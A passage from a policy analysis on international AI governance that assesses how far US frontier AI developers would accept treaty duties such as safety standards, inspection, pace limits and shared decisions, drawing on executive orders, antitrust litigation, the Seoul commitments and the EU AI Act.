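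Industry pressure has already weakened a modest demand. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given American officials 90 days to review a frontier model before its release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites consultant Craig McDonogh, who said Trump delayed signing after objections from people including David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser. The voluntary framework Trump approved in June allows 30 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. McDonogh's account doesn't show which frontier companies, if any, lobbied against the longer review.

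Competition law complicates the second of Amodei's steps. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing down. To win, they must show that the companies agreed and did not just express similar opinions. If the companies did agree, a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

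Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can still slow down by itself without an exemption.

The suit also gives the companies a reason to want a binding rule. If Congress set a speed limit for everyone, a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with its competitors. A treaty that Congress put into American law would have the same advantage.

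Lawsuits over accidents may have a similar effect. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies often accept detailed rules more readily when juries would otherwise decide how careful they should have been. They might ask for protection from such claims in return, which would leave foreign victims worse off.

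### Earlier promises

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, as Nordot reported at the time. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. One of the 16 was Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI.

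Most of the leading American developers published frameworks, but their conduct afterwards was uneven. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, finalized its draft about three months after its own deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company denied it.

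OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened their voluntary safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In 2023 Anthropic promised unilaterally to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it gave up the promise in February 2026, partly because competitors were not bound by it. These changes are good evidence that voluntary pledges weaken under competition. They also suggest that both companies might keep a stricter promise if their rivals had to keep it too.

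### How far the offers go

The table scores the five American developers on the duties a treaty might impose, based on the statements and agreements described above. Access or money counts as offered only if a company has promised it to other states.

| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | SpaceX's AI division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Wants a law | Wants a law | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge |
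| Inspection | Wants a law | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge |
| Pace limits | Wants a law | Favourable words | No offer | No offer | Favourable words |
| Access | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer |
| Money | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer |
| Shared decisions | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer | No offer |

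The companies most support duties that a domestic regulator could enforce and least support duties owed to foreigners. They have accepted inspections only from private, mostly American organisations that they chose themselves. Anthropic's planned public fund doesn't have to spend anything abroad, and OpenAI has abandoned the profit cap that most resembled the Windfall Clause. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, but neither he nor the other executives have offered foreign governments a vote on training or releases.

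Much less is known about what Chinese developers would accept. At least one, Z.AI, made the same voluntary promises in Seoul as its American rivals. A Chinese company would find it much harder to oppose a treaty that Beijing had signed, so the government's position probably matters more than the company's.

American companies submit to foreign authority when a large market requires it. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable models sold there and lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice on how to comply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign, but the law applies to both.

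This resembles the bargain that won over the chemical industry, and it supports the certification scheme's reliance on access to markets. Non-frontier states could probably get safety standards and audits from the companies by making them a condition of sale. Payments and votes on training runs would burden a developer far more, and it might give up a customer rather than accept them. Kenya has too small a market to impose even standards and audits alone, so it would need to negotiate as part of a larger group.
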